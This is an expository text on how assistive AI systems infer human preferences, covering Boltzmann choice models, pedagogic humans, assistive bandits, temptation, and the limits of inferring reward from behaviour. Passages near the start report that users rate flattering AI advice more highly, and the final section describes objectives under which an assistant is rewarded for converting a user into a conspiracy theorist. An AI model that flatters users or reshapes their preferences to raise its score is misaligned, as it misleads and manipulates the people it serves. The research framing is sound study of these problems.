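Social media is a harder test of the welfare reading because people use it so often. Before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly selected some of those who would accept $102 or less and paid them to deactivate. Deactivating freed about an hour a day and raised an index of self-reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, those who had deactivated used Facebook roughly a fifth less than those who had not.

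An assistant that took the $100 as a measure of welfare would have expected a month without Facebook to leave these people much worse off. On average they felt better, but only slightly, and the comparison left out the users most attached to the site. People who deactivated also knew less about the news. Someone who wants to stay informed may reasonably accept being a little less happy, so the result is stronger evidence against treating Facebook use as a measure of happiness than against treating it as a measure of everything a person cares about.

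A later experiment by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song examined the reason for the gap. They paid some smartphone users to cut down on social media and gave others a tool for limiting their own use. Many people set limits with the tool, which would be odd if they already chose what they thought best. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, but they observed people's use of the tool directly.

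Platforms that rank posts by predicted clicks and replies treat momentary behaviour as the goal. In an audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared such a ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking favoured emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the reader's political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Milli's earlier dissertation, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), proposed a partial remedy. The method assumes rational choice for only one rare but strong signal, such as pressing a "don't show me this" button, and uses that signal to learn what all the other clicks and replies indicate about a post's value to the user. She applied it to millions of Twitter users. The method limits the Boltzmann assumption to deliberate complaints, where it is more plausible than it is for clicks. It still depends on people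 pressing the button for posts that are bad for them and not merely for posts that annoy them.

Ratings of AI systems raise the same problem. In two experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues released in October 2025, 1,604 people read or received AI advice about conflicts with others. Flattering advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated it as better and were more willing to use that system again. The experiments do not show whether flattery left people worse off, because a person may be right in a quarrel and no one was followed for years. The ratings accurately reflect what people enjoyed at the time, but an assistant that treats them as noisy evidence of welfare will learn to give the advice that people like hearing.

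### When choosing is part of the outcome

Even a person with perfect self-control can make choices that conceal part of her welfare. Bernheim and colleagues show this for cases in which someone cares about the experience of choosing, perhaps because it brings guilt or pride. Let X be the set of options a person has and x the one she takes, and suppose that her welfare is U(X, x). Now add to it any function W(X) that depends only on which options were available:

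new welfare = U(X, x) + W(X).

W(X) adds the same amount to every option in a given set, so the best choice stays the same. Her choices therefore fit both functions equally well, no matter how much the two differ on which set of options would be better for her to have.

For Mira, X is the contents of the cupboard. Her choices from a cupboard with both drinks in it can show that she prefers coffee when both are there, but not whether she would be better off with no coffee in the house to resist. The assistant needs to know the second before it does the shopping. Asking her to decide what to stock does not fully solve the problem, because that is another choice, with whatever guilt or temptation it brings.

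Bernheim and colleagues tested whether this matters in an online experiment in which either a participant or a computer divided money between two people. They asked participants what feelings they expected from each outcome, and used the participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them. By this measure, people were better off with any given division when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves, and the difference was larger for unequal divisions. So some real people may be like the woman in the earlier case, who splits money equally but would rather be given all of it. The measure depends on people's predictions of their feelings, and dividing money with a stranger is unusual. In the researchers' surveys, though, people said that negative emotions made them avoid spending time on important decisions about health, money and careers.

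An assistance game can represent all this, because its reward R_θ(s, a_P, a_A) may depend on which player acted. But if the assistant learns only from what the person chooses, it has no evidence about how much better she would feel if the assistant chose for her. In the experiment, happiness and life satisfaction also did not fully account for the welfare that people's choices implied, so the assistant can't get that evidence just by asking Mira how happy she is.

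### Choices that the Boltzmann formula gets wrong

So far, the momentary-preference reading fits people's behavior well, since they mostly take the snack they want and click on the post that catches their attention. But the Boltzmann formula implies more than that, and some of its implications are false.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways in which people depart from the formula. The wording of a choice affects what people pick, they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, irrelevant numbers shift their estimates, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Because these effects push choices in a predictable direction, they are not noise in the formula's sense. The formula depends only on the values of the options, so if Mira takes decaffeinated coffee more often when the label reads "97 per cent caffeine-free" than when it reads "3 per cent caffeine", no value of β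 will reproduce the difference.

The formula also implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Mira values coffee and tea equally and drinks each on half of her evenings, and the assistant buys a second, identical tin of coffee. The formula now gives each tin and the tea a probability of one third, so it predicts that she will drink coffee on two thirds of evenings, although neither the drinks nor her tastes have changed. She would probably still drink coffee half the time, dividing those evenings equally between the tins. An assistant that counted the tins as separate options would then see her choose each tin 25 per cent of the time and tea 50 per cent, and with β = 1 it would conclude that coffee is worth ln 2, or 0.69, less than tea.

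A designer can avoid this error by treating the two tins as one option, but the inference then depends on judging which options count as the same and which ones the person considered at all. Milli makes the second judgement explicit. In her framework, interpreting any behaviour requires stating the options from which the person implicitly chose. Switching a robot off, for instance, is informative because the person could have left it running. If the tea has been hidden behind the flour for a month, Mira's thirty coffees were never choices of coffee over tea, and they provide very little evidence about either her cravings or her welfare.

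The formula still has some justification, since it follows from the assumption that a person must spend effort to find the best option, and it may be close enough for a choice between two familiar drinks. Its errors also matter less on the momentary-preference reading, where the assistant uses a choice mainly to decide what to do next. On the welfare reading, the assistant adds up hundreds of choices as evidence about one θ, so a small error that is always in the same direction eventually outweighs everything else.

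### Whether the assumption about wants can fail

A critic may say that the momentary-preference reading does well only because no behavior could contradict it. If θ_t is whatever explains the present choice, people act on θ_t by definition, and we learn nothing about them by assuming that they do.

The mathematics supports the critic. Suppose Mira takes coffee with probability p, where p is anything strictly between 0 and 1. Then the Boltzmann formula fits her perfectly if coffee is better than tea by

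ln(p / (1 − p)) / β.

With β = 1 and p = 0.8 the difference is 1.39, and with p = 0.1 it is −2.20. There is always an answer. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, a preliminary paper, observes that the same holds for whole sequences of actions: a suitable cost function can make the formula yield any distribution of behaviour. (Impossibility results on inferring reward go further still and show that the data can't even rule out that she is trying to do badly.)

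The best reply is that the assumption can be tested once θ_t has to explain more than one observation. A preference that usually lasts from one evening to the next has to account for several choices. A preference among three drinks has to fit all the choices Mira makes when one of them has run out, and the example of the two tins shows that the formula can fail this test. Most usefully, a designer can tie θ_t to something she can observe without looking at the choice, such as hunger. March and Gluth (2024), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, used food choices, eye-tracking and computational modelling to show that hungry people give more weight to taste, relative to health, than people who have eaten. A model in which hunger raises the reward of tasty food therefore makes a prediction before anyone chooses.

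The snack experiment can test such a model. If hunger makes unhealthy snacks more attractive, people who were hungry on the day should have taken more of them, and they did. Judging by the numbers who switched, about 90 per cent of them took an unhealthy snack, against about 76 per cent of those who had just had lunch. But hunger on the day may not fully explain the choices. Among people who had just eaten, about 82 per cent took an unhealthy snack if they had been hungry when choosing a week earlier, against about 70 per cent if they had not. With fifty people in each group, the gap could be chance. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people were influenced by their earlier plans, even though the experimenters had invited them to choose freely.

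A designer could make the model fit this result by adding loyalty to a plan to θ_t. That would be reasonable if the addition also predicted something else, such as that Mira will drink less coffee in weeks when she has written "tea" on the calendar. If the designer adds it only for this purpose, the critic is right. Changes to β should meet the same test. Lerner proposes letting a person's reliability vary with the situation, so that she can be careful in some states and careless in others, but notes that data from one person cannot distinguish this reliability from the reward itself. Distinguishing them requires a further assumption, for example that several people of varying skill pursue the same goal.

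Limiting what θ_t may be makes the momentary-preference reading falsifiable, and in simple cases the reading holds up fairly well. A designer who wants the assistant to learn from surprising behaviour has to accept those limits, and therefore accept that Mira may sometimes do something other than what she wants.

### Reading a choice as a lesson

The office-supplies game gave the person a reason to teach the assistant, but real people may not do so. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person literal if she simply pursues the reward and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to teach the assistant what the reward is. The assistant can interpret her actions either way, and it may be wrong.

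Their example is a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person who can reach her destination equally well over the grass or along the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to make the point. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot begins with even odds and sees her take the pavement. If it interprets her literally, the probability that grass is allowed falls to

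0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3.

If the robot assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher who could have shown it the grass would have done so. The robot has no good reason for that certainty if she was only walking, but if she was teaching, a robot that interprets her literally learns less than it could have.

Milli and Dragan proved that the second mismatch can never be better than the first. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and the pedagogic person, let R₀ and R₁ be the assistants that respond optimally to each, and let V(H, R) be the reward that a pair earns. Then

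V(H₁, R₁) ≥ V(H₁, R₀) ≥ V(H₀, R₀) ≥ V(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because the pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal person does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The proof applies to any game in which both players share a reward, even if the person teaches imperfectly.

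To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants recruited online. Each participant moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. The experimenters told one group just to collect points, which were worth two cents each. They told the other group that a learner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. Milli and Dragan then had a literal and a pedagogic robot guess the reward function from each participant's moves.

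As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also guessed slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, which the theorem does not predict, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage there, because it used a leading model of teaching from cognitive science, with parameters chosen to match these participants.

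Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach did so. The teaching model fitted only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When 70 per cent of simulated people taught and the rest did not, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90 per cent would still have been better than the literal robot, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody identified. A mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward.

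That last result is surprising, and Milli and Dragan give a small example of how it can happen. Put into Mira's kitchen, it involves coffee lovers and tea lovers, who may take coffee, boil the kettle or take tea. The records cover nine evenings:

| | Takes coffee | Boils the kettle | Takes tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee lovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tea lovers | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 is right about coffee lovers but has tea lovers boil the kettle two thirds of the time and take tea one third of the time, the reverse of what was recorded. Model 1 therefore makes the recorded behaviour four times as probable as model 2 does. But under either model, taking coffee or tea reveals which drink the person loves, so the assistant has to infer this only when she boils the kettle. If the assistant starts with even odds, they stay even under model 1 when the kettle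 boils, while under model 2 the probability that she is a tea lover rises to two thirds. In the records, two of the three people who boiled the kettle were tea lovers. Over those three evenings, the joint probability of the correct answers is 1/8 (0.125) under model 1 and 4/27 (0.148) under model 2.

This result depends on starting with even odds, even though six of the nine evenings involved tea lovers. With a prior of two thirds for tea lovers, model 1 would reach the same conclusion as model 2. A perfect model with a perfect prior can't be beaten in this way, but an assistant in someone's home has neither. A designer who improves its predictions of what Mira will do therefore can't assume that it has also become better at inferring why she does it.

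These results support literal interpretation as the safer default, but within limits. The experimenters told participants exactly which tiles would lose them points, so the study held the observation assumption fixed and tested only teaching. The ranking also assumes that the literal model describes a person who is not teaching. If Mira's craving leads her to take coffee when it is bad for her, both robots would misread her. Teaching can still help, since the best pair in the ranking is a person who teaches and an assistant that expects it, as in the cooking and building games.

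Suppose Mira has decided that coffee is bad for her and takes tea tonight so that the assistant will notice. With β = 1, a literal assistant divides the odds of coffee by e, a small step in the right direction after eight coffees in a row. A pedagogic assistant might rightly stop offering coffee at once. But it would also stop if she had taken tea only because the coffee tin was hard to open. On the momentary-preference reading, that mistake gives her the wrong drink once or twice, because the assistant expects her wants to change and keeps checking. On the welfare reading, the assistant assumes that tonight's tea shows what is good for her for the rest of her life.

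## Models of people who do not know or do not follow their reward

A designer can keep θ fixed and still accept that people often act against it, by giving the assistant a better model of how they choose. The assistant could then treat Mira as someone still learning what suits her, or as someone who knows what suits her but gives in to a craving. Researchers have formalised both kinds of model and proved theorems about them. They have also proved that the assistant cannot determine which model is right from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

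### A person who learns from experience

Chan and colleagues drop the observation assumption. They start from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must divide her pulls between trying machines out and playing the one that looks best. θ sets the payouts and never changes. They then put an assistant between the gambler and the machines. Each round goes as follows.

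1. The person asks for an option, based on what she has had so far and how good it was.
2. The assistant sees the request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees what the assistant picked and receives the reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

If Mira has bought four unfamiliar teas, she names one each evening, the assistant brews that one or another, and only she knows how good it was. The assistant tries to keep the total shortfall small, which is the sum over all evenings of

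(average reward of the best tea) − (average reward of the tea it served).

Mira no longer needs to know θ in advance, but she has to recognise the reward when she gets it. This is plausible for the taste of a tea but less so for welfare. She can tell by morning how a late coffee affected her sleep, but a habit that slowly damages her health may give no sign for twenty years.

Helping someone who already knows θ is easy in this setting. If she asks for the best option more often than any other, the assistant can simply serve whatever she has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected total shortfall then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. With two teas that differ by 1 and a person who asks for the better one 73 per cent of the time, the limit is

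1 / (√0.73 − √0.27)² ≈ 9.

No strategy for an ordinary bandit can guarantee this. A learner has to keep checking options that look bad, in case their poor results were just bad luck, so for some payouts her shortfall grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same rule can fail if the person is still learning. Suppose Mira knows that coffee gives her a good evening half the time. A new tea would give her one 80 per cent of the time, but she doesn't know this. She tries the tea once, has a bad evening, and asks for coffee from then on, because the tea's success rate so far is zero. The assistant serves the drink she has requested most, with ties going to her latest request, so it serves coffee too. This happens with a probability of 20 per cent, and she then has on average 0.3 fewer good evenings per day than she would with tea, for as long as the game lasts. Further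 requests for coffee don't help the assistant correct this, since they all result from the same bad evening.

### Why the assistant explores before it knows

The assistant can avoid this trap by sometimes serving a drink Mira didn't ask for. Chan and colleagues construct an assistant that serves each option on a schedule, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise serves whatever she has requested most. They prove that the average shortfall per round goes to zero if she requests the option with the best record to date more often than any other. The assistant needs to know only that her requests can't reflect teas she has barely tasted, not which tea is best.

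The people who learn best on their own aren't always the easiest to help. Suppose every evening is either good or bad, and Mira asks for the same tea again after a good evening and a random different one after a bad evening. On her own she would do poorly, because she abandons even the best tea after every bad evening. The assistant can't see how an evening went, but it can work this out from her next request, because she asks for the same tea only after a good one. It can therefore run the best available bandit strategy for her, and the pair do as well as an ideal learner would.

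Chan and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any pair can do. If the assistant is to pick the best of N options with a probability of error of at most f, the person's requests must carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. For 16 teas and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 2.6 bits.

They tested these ideas on simulated people with four options and 50 rounds, where each round gave a reward of 0 or 1. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner, and another to assist someone who knows θ and errs at random. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward compared with leaving the person alone.

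| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant with the right model | Assistant that assumes she knows θ |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
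| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, an assistant that assumed the person already knew what she liked was worse than no assistant. With the right assistant, the person who switches after every failure had a shortfall of 3.5, close to the nearly optimal learner's 3.2 without an assistant. The small loss in the bottom row comes from imperfect training, since an assistant that always did as she asked would have lost nothing.

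In a variant of the game, the assistant decided in each round whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose. The trained assistant first tried the options evenly so that the person could learn about them, then watched her choose, and finally took over with the option she seemed to prefer. An assistant trained for someone who knows θ skipped the first stage. This result gives a designer who adopts the welfare reading a reason to let the assistant introduce Mira to things she hasn't asked for, at least early on.

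The evidence comes only from simulated people with simple strategies, in a situation that never changes from round to round. An assistant with the wrong model of how a person learns can also do harm. For example, the assistant trained for the switcher reduced by 0.60 the reward of the person who mostly takes the option that has been best so far.

### What an onlooker can recover from a learner

Chan and colleagues' assistant can serve Mira a new tea and see what she asks for next. An observer who cannot intervene learns less. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out how much less under two assumptions about the learner.

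The weaker assumption is that her average shortfall per round approaches zero over time. The shortfall is called "regret", and such a person is called a no-regret learner. The onlooker can then work out what she likes best by guessing each round that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total shortfall from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than hers.

But the onlooker can't learn anything else about her preferences. Someone who takes coffee every evening has no shortfall whether coffee is worth 1 and every other drink 0, or all drinks are worth the same. Her behaviour is identical in both cases, so no method can recover the whole reward function from it. When the coffee runs out, the assistant can't tell whether to offer tea or go to the shop in the rain.

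To recover more, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person makes Boltzmann choices with a known β, using estimates of the reward that get closer to the truth over time. Her less frequent choices then show how she ranks the other options. If p(a) is the share of rounds in which she has chosen a, the onlooker estimates

R(a) = (1/β) × [log p(a) − average of log p over all options].

Suppose Mira has chosen coffee on 60 per cent of evenings, tea on 30 per cent and cocoa on 10 per cent. With β = 1, the onlooker estimates her reward as 0.83 for coffee, 0.14 for tea and −0.96 for cocoa. If the total error in Mira's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the onlooker's total error also grows at about that rate, so the onlooker's average error per round shrinks towards zero.

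As with any Boltzmann chooser, the estimates depend on the assumed β and show only the differences between options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the second limitation for the models economists use to study sequences of choices.

The welfare reading depends most on the assumption that Mira's estimates approach the truth. If she learns how coffee tastes but never connects it with her bad nights, her choices settle just as they would if she had learned everything. The onlooker then recovers the value she mistakenly gives to coffee.

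### Temptation and the value of a menu

A person may also know θ and still fail to follow it. In an economic model by Gul and Pesendorfer, which Milli analyses in her dissertation, such a person chooses in two stages. The person first chooses a menu, for instance by deciding which restaurant to go to or what to keep in the house, and later chooses from that menu while subject to temptation.

Two fixed functions describe her. The first, u(x), is how good she thinks option x is when nothing tempts her, and the second, v(x), is how tempting it is. At the table she takes whatever has the highest u(x) + v(x). When she chooses a menu A, she gives it the value

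U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

The first term is the value of what she will eat, including its temptation value. The second is a penalty for the most tempting item on the menu, whether or not she eats it.

Suppose salad has u = 3 and v = 0, and cake has u = 1 and v = 4.

| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 3 − 0 = 3 |
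| Cake only | Cake | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Salad and cake | Cake | 5 − 4 = 1 |

She eats cake whenever both are available, but she would rather go somewhere that serves only salad. Someone free of temptation would never prefer to have fewer options. The penalty also applies when she resists. If the cake's temptation were only 1.5, she would eat the salad, because 3 is more than 2.5, but the full menu would be worth only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. She would still prefer the menu without cake, which would spare her the effort of resisting.

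This model fits both readings of the hidden reward into a single fixed θ, which consists of u and v. Her preference at the table is u + v, while u is closer to her welfare, or at least to her own calm view of it.

Milli proves that we can't infer which menus the person prefers from what she eats, because her choices at the table depend only on the sum u + v, and many pairs of functions have the same sum. For example, a second person could have u = 1 and v = 2 for salad, and u = 3 and v = 2 for cake. The sums are again 3 and 5, so she eats exactly what the first person eats. But she values the salad-only menu at 1 and the full menu at 5 − 2 = 3, so taking away the cake would make her worse off. Milli shows that for any record of what someone has eaten, there is another possible person with the same record who ranks the individual items in the opposite order when she can commit to one of them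 in advance. An assistant that treats every lapse as evidence of what the person wants might move the biscuits from the back of the cupboard to the kitchen table.

The assistant can learn more by asking which of two menus she prefers. In the example, the first person ranks "salad only" above "salad and cake" and is indifferent between the full menu and "cake only". This shows that she would eat the cake, that it tempts her more, and that she thinks the salad is better. The second person is also indifferent between the full menu and "cake only", but ranks both above "salad only".

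The number of questions stays manageable because a menu's value depends on at most two items, the one she would eat and the one that tempts her most. With 20 foods, there are over a million possible menus but at most 210 different cases to rank. For n foods, Milli's method recovers the whole ranking with a number of questions that grows as n² log n, and a close approximation with about n log n.

The model implies that the assistant should ask Mira while she is calm. It assumes that she can then foresee what she will later find hard to resist, that she answers accurately, and that choosing between menus isn't itself tempting or unpleasant. The penalty in the formula is an example of the function W(X) in the earlier argument about guilt and choice.

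### Behaviour cannot separate reward from irrationality

An assistant that expects people to give in to temptation will interpret someone eating a slice of cake differently from one that expects people to love cake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an assistant can't learn which model is right from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

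They suppose that the assistant already knows the person's policy, meaning exactly what she would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing from observing her further. It must still split that policy into a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases.

1. Any reward fits her behaviour. For each one, there is a planner that produces exactly what she does, namely the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs her policy.
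2. A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, by which they mean the one that the shortest computer program can describe.
3. Every explanation must be at least about as long as a description of her behaviour, since one can compute the behaviour from it.
4. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. Mira may want nothing at all and act as she does anyway. She may get a reward of 1 for whatever she happens to do and plan perfectly, or a reward of −1 for it and always choose the worst option.
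5. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image that is about as short: reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

We therefore can't use simplicity to tell what Mira wants from its exact opposite. In the Boltzmann formula, for example, if she takes coffee on 73 per cent of evenings, coffee may be better than tea by 1 with β = 1, or worse by 1 with β = −1, in which case she tends to choose the worse drink. The earlier calculations ruled out the second possibility only by assuming that β is positive.

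The result also limits how well the assistant can act if it makes no assumptions about the planner. Whatever policy it adopts, there is a reward compatible with Mira's behaviour under which the policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under the worst reward.

One weakness is that the length of a description depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that no reasonable language would do this. They also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are considerably longer than absurd ones, because they have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate or wine. The mirror-image argument doesn't depend on this claim, and is enough to show that simplicity alone can't pick out the sensible explanation.

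It is still possible to learn preferences, since people often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, which they call normative assumptions, and that a designer has to supply some. The designer's choice of assumptions can determine whom the assistant serves well. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends Chan and colleagues' game to a risk-averse person and lets the assistant see the rewards. The assistant treats her caution as a bias and corrects it, which is a mistake if she simply prefers a reliably decent evening to a gamble on a wonderful one.

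### Distorted memories of good and bad nights

The ambiguity can also arise from an ordinary failing such as a selective memory. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a bandit learner who updates her beliefs properly but misperceives some of the outcomes. If an option succeeds with probability μ, she perceives a success with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ),

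where u is now the chance that she perceives a success as a success and v is the chance that she perceives a failure as one. Suppose Mira remembers every good night correctly but half of the bad ones as good, so that u = 1 and v = 0.5. If coffee gives her a good night 40 per cent of the time and tea 80 per cent, she experiences rates of 70 and 90 per cent. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person for whom 70 and 90 per cent are the true rates. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than a coin toss at telling the two apart.

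In this case Mira still ends up preferring tea, although the difference looks half its actual size. With u = 0 and v = 1, she would remember every night the wrong way round, so she would experience rates of 60 per cent for coffee and 20 per cent for tea and come to prefer coffee.

Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion depends on what Mira already believes. The more certain she is that coffee suits her, the more readily she explains away a bad night. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a learner has a positive probability of getting stuck on a worse option for ever. They don't know whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone, but an observer who can intervene could make the option she keeps choosing fail several times in a row and see whether she gives it up. An unbiased person would give it up, while a person with a strong enough confirmation bias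 and enough initial confidence would keep choosing it.

The test can fail for someone whose memory is distorted regardless of her beliefs. Few people would also want a kitchen assistant to deliberately spoil several of their evenings, as the test requires it to do to Mira.

### People whose patience changes

An assistant may be unable to determine a person's reward from her behaviour even if it knows exactly how she departs from rationality. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* for people who discount the future hyperbolically, as psychological experiments suggest people do. In the standard game, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then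 more slowly. Only the standard rule guarantees that a person's ranking of two plans stays the same as the plans draw nearer.

In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has the membership and is standing in the gym, exercising no longer looks worthwhile:

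−16 + 30/2 = −1.

What she does depends on how she handles the conflict. A resolute person keeps to her original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home and doesn't buy it.

Even if the assistant knows that she is naive, that k = 1, and what her β is, it can't tell whether exercise is good for her. Consider another naive person who gets 1 from buying the membership, loses 1 by exercising, and gets no later benefit. To both people, buying looks better than not buying by 1, and exercising looks worse than going home by 1, so they behave identically, including how often they slip. Without discounting, the first person would do best to exercise, for a total of 13, and the second would do best to buy the membership and go home.

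Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. In almost any environment where episodes end after a limited number of steps, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy under standard discounting. This holds unless the person's discounting over the first step matches the assistant's discount rate. An assistant that treats the reward as Mira's welfare will usually weigh her future more evenly than she does at nine in the evening, so it faces this problem.

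This problem is less severe than the one Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because further choices can resolve some of it. If the assistant could offer the two gym-goers the later benefits without the exercise, the first would usually accept and the second would be indifferent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the assistant already knows what the person would do in every such case and still can't tell what she wants.

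### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of the general principle. If two possible worlds produce exactly the same record of behaviour but call for different actions, any method that relies on the record alone has an error rate of at least one half in one of them. A longer record of the same kind doesn't reduce this error, but reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can.

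Advance commitments can distinguish some people who otherwise behave alike. In the gym example, a sophisticated person doesn't buy the membership because she knows she wouldn't use it, and someone for whom exercise has no benefits doesn't buy one either. If the gym offers a binding contract to exercise, the plan is worth 1 to the first person, so she signs, while the second refuses. A naive person who would benefit just as much expects to exercise anyway, so she will refuse the contract if it costs more than an ordinary membership. The assistant can therefore learn from a refusal only if it assumes that the person foresees her own behaviour. To treat a signature as evidence of welfare, it also has to assume that she judges better when she signs than when she later wants to stay at home.

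Stated regret is easier to collect. Suppose Mira regrets a coffee the next morning 60 per cent of the time if coffee is bad for her and 20 per cent of the time if it is good for her. If she regrets six out of eight coffees, the odds that it is bad for her rise by a factor of

(0.6/0.2)⁶ × (0.4/0.8)² ≈ 182.

This would easily outweigh the fact that she drinks the coffee if the assistant suspects she drinks it out of craving. But the conclusion depends on the two rates, and the assistant can't estimate them from Mira's mornings without already knowing whether coffee is good for her. If she would regret 60 per cent of her coffees whether or not coffee is good for her, perhaps because a tired person remembers the bad night better than the pleasant evening, the six regrets are no evidence either way.

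The assistant could also ask Mira to reflect, when she is rested and has the facts, on which of her choices were mistakes. This addresses irrationality directly, but her answer is also behaviour. In the mirror-image explanation, both what she says and what she does are reliably the opposite of what is good for her, so the assistant has to assume that people who reflect usually mean what they say and are usually right. Most people would accept this for simple cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that it is less safe for harder ones. People's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and some participants in an experiment on rational choice reversed their view of which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. If the assistant asks Mira about her sleep before the coffee, she may be more likely to call the coffee a mistake.

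## Which preferences count when preferences change

Suppose the assistant knows exactly what Mira wants at every moment, how strongly she wants it, and what she would come to want after anything it might do. On the momentary-preference reading, it still couldn't work out the best policy until someone decided whether to use Mira's nine o'clock rating of the coffee or her rating at two in the morning.

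The assistant can affect the ratings Mira gives, so some ways of adding them up give it a reason to change her. If her ratings changed only by themselves, choosing how to add them up would be a question of fairness between Mira at nine and Mira at two.

### A reward function for every state of mind

Carroll and colleagues use a single law to describe how both the world and the person change. They call their model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, and it has a separate reward function R_θ for every preference θ in Θ.

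Every R_θ can score every step, including steps at which the person has a different preference. The model therefore has one score per preference for each step, but no rule for choosing among them.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all steps, even if the person's preferences change along the way. If one policy is optimal with respect to every preference the person could come to have, it doesn't matter much which of those preferences we use to evaluate it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous.

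Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He is a conspiracy theorist by the next step if it shows them, and returns to his original preferences if it does nothing. The two versions of Bob score the assistant's actions as follows.

| | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Assistant shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

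Original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even at times when he would believe them, while converted Bob always wants to see them. Over ten steps, doing nothing is worth 100 by original Bob's preferences and −1,000 by converted Bob's. Always showing conspiracy theories is worth −1,000 by original Bob's preferences and 1,000 by converted Bob's. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

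A designer who wants a single best policy has to choose an objective, here a rule that gives each complete history one score. Some objectives create an influence incentive, which means that every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the assistant had done nothing. This definition deliberately includes changes the assistant causes as a side effect as well as those it causes because they raise the score.

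### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, the steps run from 0 to H − 1, so θ_0 is the person's preference at the start and θ_H is her preference after the last step. θ_c is a preference the designer chose, and n_t(θ) is the probability that she would have preference θ at step t if the assistant did nothing.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | What it does to original Bob |
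|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R_{θ_t}(step t) | Converts him if there are more than two steps |
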